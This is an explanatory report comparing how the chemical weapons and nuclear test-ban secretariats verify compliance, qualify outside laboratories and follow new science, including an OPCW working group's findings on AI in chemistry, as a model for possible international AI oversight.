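# How the chemical weapons and nuclear test-ban secretariats built their technical expertise, and whether AI oversight could do the same

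## The two treaties and what their secretariats must be able to detect

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, checks whether states comply with the treaty banning chemical weapons. The Preparatory Commission for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), in Vienna, does the same for the treaty banning nuclear tests. In each body, member states meet and vote, while a permanent staff of scientists, engineers, inspectors and administrators does the technical work. This staff is called the Technical Secretariat at the OPCW and the Provisional Technical Secretariat in Vienna, because the test-ban treaty is not yet in force. The CTBTO does not formally exist yet either, but people commonly use its name for the commission and its staff.

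Both secretariats are known for their technical competence, which is why they come up in discussions of whether an international body could oversee artificial intelligence (AI). How far the comparison helps depends on what their staffs do, and the two staffs' work and legal conditions are rather different.

### One treaty in force, one not

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons and obliges its members to destroy any they hold. It could enter into force once any 65 states had ratified it, and did so in April 1997. In its report on 2024, the OPCW (2025) counted 193 states parties. Eight had declared chemical weapons, including one listed publicly only as "a State Party" because it asked the OPCW to keep its name confidential. The United States was the last to finish destroying its stockpile, in July 2023. By then the Technical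 Secretariat had verified the destruction of about 70,494 tonnes of declared agents in the most dangerous category.

A country's declaration can omit weapons. Since Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, inspectors and the new Syrian authorities have found large quantities of lethal weapons that Syria had never declared, according to a November 2026 report in The Times of Israel, *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*.

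The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, open for signature since 1996, bans all nuclear explosions, of any size and in any environment. The CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat of the Preparatory Commission* (2025) reports that 187 states had signed it and 178 had ratified it by August 2025. By July 2026 the totals were 188 and 179 (CTBTO, 2026). That is nearly three times the number of ratifications the Convention needed to take effect. But the test-ban treaty can take effect only after all 44 states listed in an annex have ratified it. They are the states that took part in the 1996 session of the negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors at the time.

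Thirty-five of the 44 had ratified by August 2025. Of the other nine, China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States have signed without ratifying, and India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed. Russia had ratified, but its parliament withdrew the ratification in October 2023. Russian officials presented this as a response to the United States' failure to ratify for more than two decades (Mukhatzhanova and Alvira, *Nuclear Testing*, 2026). In 2025 the United States cast the only vote against the resolution on the treaty in a UN General Assembly committee, and explained that it was not pursuing ratification. The treaty cannot enter into force until all nine ratify.

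In the meantime, signing alone obliges a state to respect the treaty's central purpose, according to *The CTBT, the Global Nuclear Test Moratorium, and New U.S. Threats* (Kimball, 2025). North Korea, the only state to have tested nuclear weapons in this century, never signed.

### A molecule in a sample, a signal at a distance

Chemical weapons analysis starts with a physical sample, such as soil, a swab, a piece of a munition or a tube of blood. The laboratory has to establish whether the sample contains a particular toxic chemical or the traces that such a chemical leaves behind. The secretariat in The Hague has nothing to analyse unless someone goes to the site or hands over a sample.

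In 2024, Ukraine asked the OPCW for a technical assistance visit after an incident in the Dnipropetrovsk region that reportedly involved a toxic chemical. The OPCW sent a team, which gathered documents and digital files and took custody of samples that Ukraine had already collected. Two designated laboratories, which are national laboratories approved by the OPCW for such analysis, found the riot control agent CS. Whether its use was lawful depends on who released it and why, because the Convention allows police to use riot control agents but forbids soldiers to use them as a method of warfare. Investigators have to establish those facts from witnesses, documents and the record of where the sample came from.

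Inspectors spend most of their time on a more routine task, visiting chemical plants to check them against what states have declared. The Convention sorts chemicals of concern into three schedules, roughly by how dangerous they are and how little peaceful use they have, and states must declare the plants that handle them. Of the 200 industry inspections in 2024, 63 were at plants that handle scheduled chemicals, and 137 were at other chemical plants whose equipment could in principle make more dangerous chemicals than the ones they sell.

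The CTBTO detects explosions from a distance. An underground explosion shakes the rock, one in the sea sends sound through the water, and one in the air produces sound too low for people to hear. Any of them may also release radioactive particles or gases that drift with the wind. The International Monitoring System (IMS), with 321 planned stations and 16 laboratories around the world, is designed to detect these signals. Within hours of a suspected explosion, member states receive its location, time, depth and magnitude. Later measurements of radioactivity may show whether it was nuclear, which seismic data alone can't establish.

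The network does not need the cooperation of the state under suspicion, because sensors in neighbouring countries also record the wave. This is a large advantage over a system that needs access to the scene. The network is less reliable for small explosions. The treaty bans nuclear explosions of any size, but CTBTO Executive Secretary Robert Floyd has said that the network can assess an event's cause with confidence above about 500 tonnes of TNT. A state could break the treaty with a smaller explosion and leave a record too faint to interpret.

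### Who decides that a state has broken the rules

The CTBTO's staff supply data and leave the conclusions to states. The International Data Centre, the part of the secretariat that processes the stations' recordings, has the task of supporting what the CTBTO calls "the verification responsibilities of States". Every signatory can get both the raw data and the analysed results, so a government that distrusts the staff's analysis can do its own.

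In practice, this makes public statements very restrained. In February 2026 the United States alleged that China had carried out a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020, which China denied. Floyd confirmed that the network had recorded two very small seismic events 12 seconds apart at that time, but he drew no further conclusion because the events were too small to support one.

The OPCW's staff come closer to making judgements. According to an OPCW vacancy notice, *Director, Verification (D-2) (Re-opened)*, the Verification Division's purpose is to give the Director-General the means to assess whether states comply with the Convention. In Syria, a Declaration Assessment Team has examined whether the country's account of its own programme was complete, and a Fact-Finding Mission has looked into whether anyone used toxic chemicals as weapons. Since a June 2018 decision by the member states,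 an Investigation and Identification Team has also been able to name the perpetrators where use is established or likely.

Naming perpetrators was a change of role, and some members have never accepted it. The Trench's *OPCW*, an account of the 2021 conference of member states, records that Russia led an attempt to delete the team's activities from the OPCW's annual report and that Laos declared the team to be outside the Convention's mandate. Better chemistry would not resolve this dispute, because it is about the team's authority.

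The OPCW's power to identify those responsible for chemical attacks has not extended automatically from Syria to other conflicts. In the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, Britain's delegate to the November 2026 conference called independent OPCW identification of those responsible for chemical attacks in Ukraine "the necessary next step". By the British account, the Technical Secretariat had so far confirmed that the method of Ukraine's national investigation met its standards, but had not itself identified who was responsible.

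Even when the staff name a culprit, states decide what happens next, and no laboratory result can compel their decision. States suspended Syria's rights and privileges in the OPCW in April 2021. In July 2026, with a new government in Damascus, the Executive Council restored them by consensus, adopting a Qatari draft that 66 other states co-sponsored (Abdulghany, *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*).

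### Who may go and look

Because the Convention is in force, its members have already accepted inspectors on their territory. The Technical Secretariat carried out 229 inspections in 2024, and the member states have approved 210 industry inspections for 2026 and 241 for 2027. The Convention also provides for two more confrontational procedures. In a challenge inspection, one member demands a visit to a site in another. In an investigation of alleged use, inspectors examine a claim that somebody has used chemical weapons. No state requested either in 2024, but the OPCW keeps staff in its Inspectorate Division assigned to train for both (OPCW, 2025). It has done its difficult work on other non-routine missions, such as the Syrian missions and the visit to Ukraine. These took 820 of the 3,530 days inspectors spent on mission in 2024, or nearly a quarter.

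The test-ban treaty also provides for on-site inspection, which the CTBTO describes as the ultimate verification measure. States can request an inspection only after the treaty enters into force. Until then the staff develop equipment, train inspectors and hold exercises, but they cannot inspect a suspected test site. Mukhatzhanova and Alvira note that the CTBTO cannot take the American claim of a Chinese test further without on-site inspections or the treaty's procedure for consultation and clarification, and that the time that has passed since 2020 makes the question harder to settle. The monitoring network could run provisionally because willing states agreed to host stations, but an inspection needs the consent of the suspected state, and only a treaty in force secures that in advance.

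### Staff and money

The CTBTO reports the number of staff in post and gives its budget in dollars, while the OPCW reports the number of budgeted posts and gives its budget in euros. The table uses 2025 figures for both and converts the OPCW's budget to dollars at the rate the CTBTO used in July 2025, US$1 to €0.856. The OPCW figures come from the draft revised budget that its Director-General sent to member states in July 2024 (OPCW 2024).

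| 2025 | OPCW | CTBTO |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 471 fixed-term posts | 340 people (31 July) |
| Of these, professional grade or above | 295 | 227 |
| Budget | €82.13 million | US$139.31 million |
| Budget in US dollars | about $95.9 million | $139.31 million |

Special funds for security, equipment and similar items would bring the OPCW's total to €87.6 million, or about $102 million. Its budget has hardly changed since. In November 2025, the OPCW (2025) approved €82.9 million for 2026, including special funds. The staff comparison is less exact than the budget comparison because some budgeted posts are always vacant. The CTBTO's fact sheet of July 2026 gives different, rounded figures of nearly 300 staff and a budget of about $130 million, so the exact 2025 numbers are a safer basis for comparison.

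On these figures the CTBTO has roughly 45 per cent more money than the OPCW and over a quarter fewer people. Equipment probably accounts for much of the difference. Between 1997 and 2025 the CTBTO put $558 million, about 18 per cent of the money it received, into a fund for installing and upgrading stations, and it also has to keep them running. The OPCW has no comparable hardware. Its largest technical group is its 103 inspectors, while its laboratory has 13 posts and the team that identifies who used chemical weapons in Syria has seven.

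Thirteen posts are too few for the OPCW's analytical work, so it also relies on designated laboratories, which belong to states and employ chemists on national payrolls. The test-ban secretariat in Vienna also depends on states, because the countries that host its auxiliary seismic stations are responsible for running them and meet most of the cost. The secretariats' budgets of $96 million and $139 million therefore understate the cost of a competent technical overseer. A secretariat may also not receive its full budget on time. By November 2026, about a quarter of the OPCW's money for the year had not arrived, and its Director-General announced a pause in operations from December.

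### The claim from 1946

The idea that an overseer needs first-rate technical expertise is as old as nuclear arms control. In 1946 the Acheson–Lilienthal report, which a group of advisers wrote for the US State Department, argued that an international atomic authority that only policed others would fall behind them and fail to attract able staff. The authority would have to do leading research and development itself to know what to look for.

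The OPCW and the CTBTO look like counter-examples to the 1946 argument. Neither builds weapons or competes with the national programmes it watches, so if the argument held for every kind of oversight, both should be mediocre. The OPCW also limits professional staff to seven years of service in total, according to its *Recruitment Information* page, so it cannot keep its experts for long. The two bodies' competence must come from something other than doing the work they oversee. The sources of that competence matter for AI because the leading expertise is inside the companies that an international body would have to check. Such a body could copy the OPCW or the CTBTO only if the same sources were available to it.

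## How outside laboratories qualify to analyse samples for the OPCW

The OPCW tests the designated laboratories rather than managing them, because they belong to states. It sends participating laboratories samples whose contents they have to identify, grades their reports and publishes each laboratory's grade. Only laboratories with a good recent record receive real samples.

While diplomats were still negotiating the Convention, Finnish chemists coordinated trials in which laboratories in several countries analysed the same simulated samples and compared their results. Official proficiency tests began in 1996. In May 1997, weeks after the Convention took effect, the first conference of member states adopted rules for designating laboratories based on their test results. By March 2026 the OPCW had completed 58 tests with environmental samples (soil, water and other material from a site) and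 ten with blood and urine.

### One test from start to finish

Two designated laboratories volunteer to help the Technical Secretariat organise each test. One prepares the samples and the other evaluates the participants' reports. In the 58th environmental test, which ran from October 2025 to March 2026, a laboratory of South Korea's Agency for Defense Development prepared the samples and Spain's chemical weapons verification laboratory evaluated the reports (OPCW, 2026).

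The jobs of preparing and evaluating each test rotate among laboratories, and governments on poor terms can end up checking each other's work. In its schedule for 2026, the OPCW (2025) assigned preparation of the 59th test to a Belgian defence laboratory and evaluation to a Chinese one. It assigned the two jobs for the 60th test to laboratories from Norway and the United States.

Preparing a test takes months. Before the 56th test, chemists at Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory devised scenarios that resembled investigations of a suspected chemical release, then checked repeatedly that the samples met the OPCW's standards, according to Wired-Gov's *A quarter century of chemical weapons prevention*. The preparing laboratory adds "spiking chemicals" to the samples. The 58th test had seven, and none was a weapon. One was triethanolamine, which the Convention controls even though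 many cosmetics contain it. Another was thiodiglycol, which forms when mustard gas reacts with water. Real investigators face similar traces, because a chemical agent has often broken down by the time anyone takes a sample.

Thirty laboratories analysed the samples, 25 of them for a grade and five as ungraded trial participants. Participants have 15 days between opening the samples and submitting a report. The organisers tell them the purpose and scenario of the test but not which chemicals to look for. A checklist would not help much, since the Convention's schedules cover whole families of chemicals as well as individual substances. One entry may describe a molecular skeleton with many possible side groups, and each variant has its own precursors and breakdown products, so the number of possible answers is effectively unlimited.

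### How a chemist identifies the molecule

The chemist starts by extracting the chemicals from the soil or water, often with a solvent. The extract may contain hundreds of substances, so the chemist then separates them. In gas chromatography, a stream of gas carries the vaporised extract through a long, thin tube coated on the inside. Molecules that cling to the coating travel more slowly than the rest, so each substance leaves the tube at a characteristic time.

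This works for chemicals that vaporise without decomposing, but many breakdown products of nerve agents do not vaporise well. The chemist can convert them into more volatile compounds or use liquid chromatography, in which a liquid carries the extract through a column packed with fine particles.

A mass spectrometer sits at the end of the tube or column. It gives the arriving molecules an electric charge, usually breaks them into fragments, and measures the mass of the fragments. The pattern of masses, called a mass spectrum, is distinctive for many substances. But closely related molecules can have almost identical spectra, so the chemist also needs the arrival time, and has to compare both with reference data or with a pure specimen of the suspected chemical. If no supplier has the specimen, the laboratory may have to make it within the 15 days. For a firm identification, the OPCW normally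 expects consistent results from two different techniques, at least one of them a spectrometric method such as mass spectrometry.

The report must include all of this evidence. In the 58th test, a Hungarian army laboratory correctly named all seven chemicals but scored zero because its data were insufficient for each one. Eight laboratories missed the top grade by one chemical, and seven of them had named that chemical but lost the point on the supporting data. This strictness suits the purpose, because a government that disputes a finding will look for gaps in the evidence, and a correct answer that nobody else can check could not be defended.

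### What the grades reward and punish

A laboratory receives an A if it identifies every chemical spiked into the samples with sufficient data, a B if it identifies all but one, a C if it identifies more than half, and a D if it identifies less than half. In the 58th test, the 25 graded participants received 12 A's, eight B's, three C's and two D's. The two assisting laboratories each received an A for carrying out their work properly. Participants discussed the preliminary results with the secretariat in February 2026 and had two weeks to comment before the OPCW published the final grades in March.

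A laboratory that reports a false positive gets an F, however good the rest of its report is. In the 57th test, in 2025, an Algerian police laboratory identified six of the seven chemicals with good data, which would normally have earned a B. It failed because it also reported a chemical that the evaluators classified as a false positive (OPCW, 2025). In a real investigation, a false positive could lead states to accuse a government of something it did not do, whereas a missed chemical would weaken the investigation.

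Some unexpected substances do not count against a laboratory that reports them. Participants in the 58th test reported five such "non-scoring chemicals", and no participant failed. A laboratory that sends its report late gets an F with an asterisk, which is a milder failure than a plain F. A laboratory that makes an error must explain the cause and the remedy in writing, or the OPCW bars it from the next test.

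Letter grades are not fully comparable from one test to the next. Twelve of 25 graded participants received an A in the 58th test, compared with two of 17 in the 57th. Part of the gap arose because several of the strongest laboratories did not take part in the 57th, but the choice of chemicals also matters. The OPCW (2025) used eight spiking chemicals in the 56th test, and all 16 laboratories that submitted a report but fell short of an A missed one of them, N,N-diisopropylethanimidamide. At least 11 laboratories missed a closely related chemical in the 57th. The rule for designation makes no allowance for an unusually hard test.

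A more basic limit is that participants know the test date in advance. In Forensic Magazine's *National Lab to Complete Real-world Proficiency Tests for Chemical Weapons*, Armando Alcaraz, who led this work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, described preparing the instruments and quality-control samples as the date approached. The grade therefore measures a laboratory at its best, whereas a real case may arrive when the best analyst is on leave or an instrument is broken.

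### The designation rule, applied to real records

To be designated by the OPCW, a laboratory must be accredited to ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories, for the analysis of chemical warfare agents and related compounds. It must also have taken at least three of the last five OPCW proficiency tests, and its three most recent grades must be three A's, or two A's and a B. To keep its designation, it must take a test at least once every calendar year.

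The OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (23 March 2026) gives the grades of 29 designated laboratories in 24 states. The OPCW had temporarily suspended four of them. The table shows six of the laboratories' records, with a dash where a laboratory has no grade for a test.

| Laboratory | 53rd (2023) | 54th (2023) | 55th (2024) | 56th (2024) | 57th (2025) | 58th (2025) | Last three grades meet the rule |
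|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain, LAVEMA | – | A | – | B | – | A | Yes |
| Germany, Bundeswehr institute | A | – | – | B | – | A¹ | Yes |
| India, Indian Institute of Chemical Technology | – | A | – | C | C | B | No |
| Japan, Ground Self-Defense Force | A | – | – | C | C | B | No |
| Romania, CBRN defence centre | B | – | – | D | C | B | No |
| Poland, CBRN control centre | – | A | – | A | C | – | No |

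The superscript on Germany's last grade marks an A that a laboratory received without taking the test, as an earlier edition of the list explains (OPCW, 2024). *Additional Guidelines on the Designation of Laboratories* (OPCW, 2015), a decision by the member states, allows a designated laboratory that has analysed authentic samples well to receive an automatic A in the next test. The authentic work must have taken at least as much effort as a test, the report must be of test quality, and the laboratory must have correctly analysed the control samples, whose contents the secretariat knew. The member states adopted this exemption because compulsory tests were a heavy burden on laboratories already busy with real cases.

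An A with a superscript is therefore at least as good as an ordinary A, and may be better evidence because it comes from work on authentic samples rather than a test. The 2026 grades fit this reading, as none of the 11 laboratories with a superscript in the last three tests took part in the test for which it received one. The OPCW keeps secret which laboratories work on which case, but these grades imply that laboratories in 11 countries, including China, Iran and the United States, have recently done satisfactory work on authentic samples.

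Spain's record of A, B, A meets the rule, while the Indian institute's C, C, B fails it. The Indian chemists came close, identifying 20 of the 22 spiking chemicals across the three tests, but they provided sufficient data for only 17. Spain's laboratory got its B in the 56th test because it missed the chemical that many others also missed, and the rule allows one such miss in three tests.

Exactly four of the 29 records fail the rule on grades: those of the Indian institute and the Japanese, Romanian and Polish laboratories. These are almost certainly the four that the OPCW has suspended. If the OPCW applies the rule as written, two A's in a row would restore the Indian, Japanese and Romanian laboratories, since each would then have B, A, A.

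Poland's laboratory has only one bad grade, a C, but will take longer to regain its status because it needs three more graded tests before the C drops out of its last three results. It identified all seven chemicals in the 58th test, but the result did not count because the laboratory was a trial participant.

The OPCW seems to apply the requirement to have taken three of the last five tests less strictly. In March 2026, seven of the 29 laboratories, including Sweden's and Switzerland's, had grades for only two of the last five tests, though those grades were good. A laboratory that takes one test a year will sometimes have grades for three of the last five and sometimes for two.

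These standings may have changed since, because the secretariat had scheduled the 59th test for April 2026 and the discussion of its results for July. The Sussex Harvard Information Bank's catalogue of *OPCW institutional documents* lists no later status note from mid-September to early November 2026, but this collection on chemical and biological weapons is still incomplete.

### Losing the right to analyse samples

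Whether the OPCW suspends a laboratory or withdraws its designation, the Director-General stops choosing it to analyse authentic samples, though it may still do other work for the OPCW. A suspended laboratory keeps its designation while it tries to recover, but a laboratory that has lost its designation must earn it again.

The OPCW's *Designation of Laboratories for the Analysis of Authentic Biomedical Samples* (2015) gives the clearest account of the grounds for suspending a laboratory or withdrawing its designation. Member states wrote these rules for blood and urine in line with their 2000 guidelines for other samples. A laboratory is suspended if it receives a C or a D or reports late. It loses its designation for a false positive, getting control samples wrong, skipping a year of testing, losing its accreditation, failing to recover from a suspension, collusion, or falsifying results.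 Under these rules, a laboratory can thus repair gaps in its skill, but it loses its designation at once for a result that could mislead an investigation.

Algeria's laboratory appears to have lost its designation this way. It was on the August 2024 list, failed the 57th test in 2025 because it reported a false positive, and was not on the March 2026 list. It is the only laboratory on the first list that is missing from the second.

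The number of designated laboratories grew from 24 (OPCW, 2022) to 26 (OPCW, 2023) and 30 in 2024, then fell to 29. Excluding suspended laboratories, the number to which the OPCW could send environmental samples fell more, from 29 in August 2024 to 25 in March 2026.

### Blood and urine

Blood and urine can show that a chemical entered someone's body, whereas soil from a bomb crater can show only that the chemical was there. A patient may also still carry traces after someone has cleaned or destroyed the site. Nerve agents, for example, attach to proteins in the blood, and their breakdown products leave the body in urine.

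Biomedical samples contain very low concentrations of the chemicals being sought and many natural substances that interfere with the analysis. According to the OPCW's *Designated Laboratories* page, biomedical work needs more sensitive instruments, specialised methods and experience with biological material. The OPCW therefore runs a separate annual test and awards a separate designation, which it has been able to do since 2016. A laboratory can hold either designation or both. To hold the biomedical designation, it needs two A's, or an A and a B, in its last two biomedical tests.

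The OPCW's tenth biomedical test, in 2025, used the Novichok nerve agents A-230 and A-232 and the acid that each breaks down into (OPCW, 2025). Of 24 graded participants, 22 identified all four chemicals. One had too little data for one chemical, and the other, a Moroccan police laboratory, missed all four and reported two false positives.

This is a far better result than in the environmental test of the same year, in which two of 17 participants received an A. Fifteen of the 24 participants in the blood test were also on the environmental list of March 2026, so most were experienced. The test also used four chemicals from one small group, which probably left less room for error than the seven from several groups in the environmental test. The better result therefore does not show that blood is easier to analyse than soil.

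The biomedical test also brings in civilian health and forensic institutions, such as the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and Japan's National Research Institute of Police Science.

The OPCW is also extending the scheme to toxins of biological origin. Ricin, for example, is a protein from castor beans and is far too large for gas chromatography, so a laboratory that is excellent at analysing nerve agents may have no suitable method for it. The OPCW ran seven exercises and a first trial test between 2016 and 2024, and completed a second trial on ricin in March 2026 (OPCW, 2026). The scheme is still expanding almost 30 years after its official start, and each new class of substance takes years of trials before a grade counts.

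### An uneven network

Only 24 of the OPCW's 193 member states have a laboratory on the March 2026 list. Fourteen of these states are in Europe, counting Russia and Türkiye, and seven are in Asia. The others are Australia, Brazil and the United States. No African or Arab state is on the list. Most of the 29 laboratories are military. Nineteen have names that refer to defence or the armed forces, and the real number is higher. France's laboratory, for instance, is not among the 19 but belongs to the state armaments agency.

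A government under investigation could therefore object that other countries' armies will analyse the evidence against it. Proficiency tests cannot settle that objection, because they do not measure impartiality. One practical reason for the military's large share is that the work requires a place to handle nerve agents safely and a stock of reference chemicals, and few civilian institutes have another use for either. However, China, Iran, Russia, Britain and the United States all had laboratories in good standing in March 2026, so the OPCW need not rely on one political camp.

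On the geographic spread of laboratories, the OPCW says that any laboratory in any member state can apply and that it helps newcomers prepare. They usually start with an entry-level exercise, the Chemical Analysis Competency Test. A twinning programme then pairs them with a designated laboratory, and the two exchange staff for hands-on training.

With this help, Algeria's laboratory earned OPCW designation after ten years of preparation. According to its own account in the OPCW's Africa Bulletin (OPCW, 2025), the laboratory began working on chemicals covered by the Convention in 2014. It took eight competency tests, sent staff to Finland for training, and was twinned with the German Bundeswehr institute from 2021. It was accredited in 2022 and then scored a B and two A's in the official tests. In April 2024 it became Africa's first designated laboratory since 2006, but it was off the list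 again within two years.

The OPCW has tried to make the list more representative through training rather than by relaxing the standard, which would make a designation worth less to everyone, including the new laboratories. In early 2026 it invited African applicants to an analytical skills course in Pretoria and a sampling course in Algiers. Training does not remove the financial obstacle. The OPCW supplies the test samples free of charge, but the laboratory or its government pays for the analysis, and for the instruments and staff needed to do it every year.

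Several African laboratories are getting closer to qualifying, though laboratories from seven African states are unlikely to do so soon. Six laboratories from five African countries took part in the 58th test. South Africa's Protechnik received a B, and one of Morocco's two laboratories identified all seven chemicals as a trial participant. The laboratory of Nigeria's food and drug agency rose from a D in the 56th test to a C in the 57th and a B in the 58th. If it received A's in its next two tests, it would meet the grade requirement.

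## The OPCW's own laboratory

The designated laboratories depend on the OPCW's own, much smaller laboratory, which has 13 posts. It organises their proficiency tests, maintains the reference data they compare their results with, prepares and certifies inspectors' instruments, and trains analytical chemists. It also receives the samples that inspectors bring back, splits them, sends portions to designated laboratories and stores the rest.

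The laboratory leaves analysis that might support an accusation to designated outside laboratories. In January 2026, for example, an OPCW team took four samples at a Syrian site where an earlier sample had tested positive for a chemical warfare agent. Designated laboratories would analyse them, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). Sending samples out takes time, but a government that disputes the result has to discredit the outside laboratories as well as the secretariat.

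### The reference database

The OPCW Central Analytical Database holds reference data on chemicals relevant to the Convention. OPCW (2026) lists six kinds of data in the January 2026 release. Three come from forms of mass spectrometry. Another records how a substance absorbs infrared light, and a fifth records how its atomic nuclei behave in a magnetic field. The sixth is the retention index, which expresses when a chemical reaches the end of a gas chromatography column relative to a series of standard hydrocarbons. This lets laboratories with different instruments compare results.

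Around 2014, the database held about 5,200 mass spectra and 4,500 retention indices. It can never be complete, because many of the chemicals that the schedules cover have never been made.

To add an entry under the OPCW's *Procedures for the Evaluation of Data* (2024), a laboratory that has measured a chemical submits the data with the chemical's structure and details of the instrument and its settings. An ordinary mass spectrum must start at a mass of 40 or lower and extend to 50 units above the molecule's mass. The laboratory must also supply a retention index if it can measure one.

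At least three specialists in the technique then review the data and comment in writing. Each can accept the entry, accept it with minor corrections, reject it, postpone it or ask for a discussion. They meet as members of the Validation Group, a panel of experienced analysts, and have to agree on a decision. The group proposes accepted entries to the Director-General, who proposes them to the Executive Council. The diplomats on the Council make the final decision on whether a spectrum enters the database. This is slow, but a member state will find it harder to dispute reference data that the Council has approved.

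The specialists also revise their own criteria. In April 2024 the group dropped an isotope-ratio requirement for high-resolution mass spectra, and seven entries it had postponed at the previous meeting then passed (OPCW (2024)). If someone finds evidence that an existing entry is wrong, the group re-evaluates it. If it is the only entry for that chemical, a laboratory should remeasure the chemical as a priority.

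Inspectors who analyse samples on site use a smaller version of the database, which contains only mass spectra and retention indices. A selection programme lets them load part of it for a given inspection. They may use data on chemicals outside the schedules only if the inspected state agrees. This restriction helps protect chemical plants' legitimate secrets, because an instrument that can identify only scheduled chemicals reveals little about a plant's other products. But it may also miss a revealing breakdown product that the schedules do not list.

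### From Rijswijk to a new centre

The OPCW opened its laboratory and a store for inspection equipment in 1996 in Rijswijk, just outside The Hague. At first the staff mainly supported the destruction of declared stockpiles, routine industry inspections and cooperation with member states. Later they also had to respond to new kinds of chemical weapon, equip more non-routine missions and provide more training.

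The building could not accommodate this work. The OPCW rented it and had no room to expand, and the infrastructure had not had a major upgrade since the laboratory moved in, according to the web page of the OPCW's *Centre for Chemistry and Technology*. In November 2017 the secretariat presented the case for a new building to member states.

Construction of the Centre for Chemistry and Technology began in June 2021, and the King of the Netherlands inaugurated it on 12 May 2023. It has a floor area of 5,700 square metres and is 12 kilometres from the OPCW's headquarters (OPCW (2023)). It houses the laboratory, classrooms, an indoor training area and a Technology and Training Hub, where staff test new equipment.

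The project had a budget of €33.5 million, about two-fifths of what the OPCW spends in a year, and voluntary contributions paid for all of it. Fifty-seven countries, the European Union and other donors, including several chemical societies, gave €34.6 million. The European Union gave €8.1 million, Canada about €6.6 million and the United States $7 million, together roughly 60 per cent of the total. China gave $30,000, and Russia is not on the list of donors.

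Voluntary funding spared the member states an argument over higher dues. But it meant the OPCW could modernise its laboratory only because a few rich members wanted it to, and the organisation may have to find donors again when this building ages.

The Centre now hosts a lot of training, although most courses still happen elsewhere. Between the Executive Council's sessions of October 2025 and March 2026, the secretariat held 30 courses for staff who inspect industry, 13 of them at the Centre. It also held 36 events for experts from member states, six of them there.

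### Research in support of verification

The OPCW allows the Centre to research better ways to detect and identify chemicals for verification, alone or with partner laboratories and universities. When the Centre opened, Chemistry World's *Chemical weapons watchdog opens new lab as end nears for deadly munitions* predicted that it would give the OPCW more time for chemical forensics, which uses impurities and other traces to work out where a chemical came from. The article also predicted closer checks on chemicals with both civilian and military uses.

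The laboratory's current work includes toxins of biological origin. In January 2026 the Centre received the first participant in a research fellowship for African member states, who is spending six months studying toxins under the laboratory's direction.

The laboratory almost certainly handles at least traces of warfare agents, since it receives samples that may contain them. The OPCW's web page on the Centre has no information on quantities or on whether the laboratory makes any agents itself. The page lists no scientific papers, only official notes about the building project. An outsider therefore has to judge the laboratory mainly by the services it provides, such as the proficiency tests and the database.

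The OPCW's laboratory works on methods for checking chemicals, and the organisation relies on outside experts to keep up with the wider science. This is very different from the research-led authority that the Acheson–Lilienthal report proposed.

### How the OPCW follows new science

The Scientific Advisory Board is a group of scientists who advise the Director-General on developments that affect the Convention. He uses their advice to inform the member states. When a subject needs more specialised knowledge, he can set up a temporary working group of board members and other experts. Earlier groups dealt with verification, investigative science and biological toxins. A group on chemical forensics finished its work at the end of 2025.

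The board followed AI for years before there was a working group on the subject. It noted the growth of chemical databases in 2012, recommended in 2018 that it and the secretariat keep assessing AI, and held a two-day workshop on AI in chemistry in 2022. On the board's recommendation, the Director-General announced a working group in July 2024 (OPCW (2025)). The group's mandate ran from January to December 2025, and its final report, the OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), appeared in March 2026.

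The group had 15 members from 14 states, drawn from the board, universities, and the technology and chemical industries. It heard 26 presentations, half of them by invited experts. Governments that disagree bitterly over chemical weapons investigations were still able to cooperate on this technical study. The European Union and the United States paid for the group's activities, and China hosted one of its three full meetings, in Shanghai.

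Its terms of reference covered six areas, including planning chemical syntheses, automating laboratories, predicting chemical properties, and training. In each area the members asked what AI had made possible, which obstacles would remain, and what might speed or slow its adoption. They also asked which signs would reveal misuse and which applications were mature enough for the OPCW to use.

#### What the group found

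Making a warfare agent has traditionally required access to ingredients and special equipment, as well as skills that chemists learn through practice, such as rescuing a failing reaction. AI retrosynthesis software can now help with part of this by working backwards from a desired molecule to simpler starting materials and proposing a series of reactions. The group concluded that such tools lower the technical barriers to planning a synthesis and shorten the search for a workable route. Some suppliers offer them with little or no check on who the user is. Users still need to obtain the ingredients and find a safe place to work.

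Automated laboratories could make the physical work easier too. In a cloud laboratory, a customer sends instructions over the internet and machines at the provider's site carry out the experiment. The group cited a RAND count of 15 organisations that offer this service. In a self-driving laboratory, software also uses the results of one experiment to choose the next. The group found that these systems were still most common in advanced research but were becoming cheaper to use and easier to access remotely.

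This could weaken familiar warning signs for the OPCW. An investigator might look for a suspicious equipment purchase or an experienced chemist on the payroll, but someone who uses a remote laboratory may need neither. The group therefore suggested other indicators, such as unusual queries on synthesis platforms and anonymous use of those platforms for sensitive questions. The OPCW has no mandate to regulate the misuse of AI, so it would share these indicators with national authorities and leave them to act.

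#### What it recommended

The group made 16 recommendations. The most practical is to use an AI system to convert states' declarations about their chemical plants into machine-readable text, translate them and extract the data, with an expert reviewing each record. The secretariat could then search years of declarations for inconsistencies, which is laborious when they are on paper or in several languages.

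For chemical analysis, the group recommended that the secretariat evaluate AI models that interpret spectra or combine readings from several sensors, and develop its own where necessary. It proposed workshops with the designated laboratories to find promising models, and wanted claims about the models' performance checked independently. It also recommended hiring data scientists and software engineers, whose skills it considered critical to making full use of AI. In its presentation, *Temporary Working Group on Artificial Intelligence* (OPCW, 2026), the group insisted on human oversight and left political questions to the Director-General and the member states.

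A riskier recommendation is to explore AI tools that search for unknown routes to warfare agents, especially routes that start from uncontrolled chemicals. The results would help the OPCW prepare, but they would also help anyone who wanted to make such an agent. Between October 2025 and March 2026 the organisation blocked more than 17,000 potentially malicious emails, some of them part of a campaign to plant advanced malware. It would need to be very sure of its security before storing the results.

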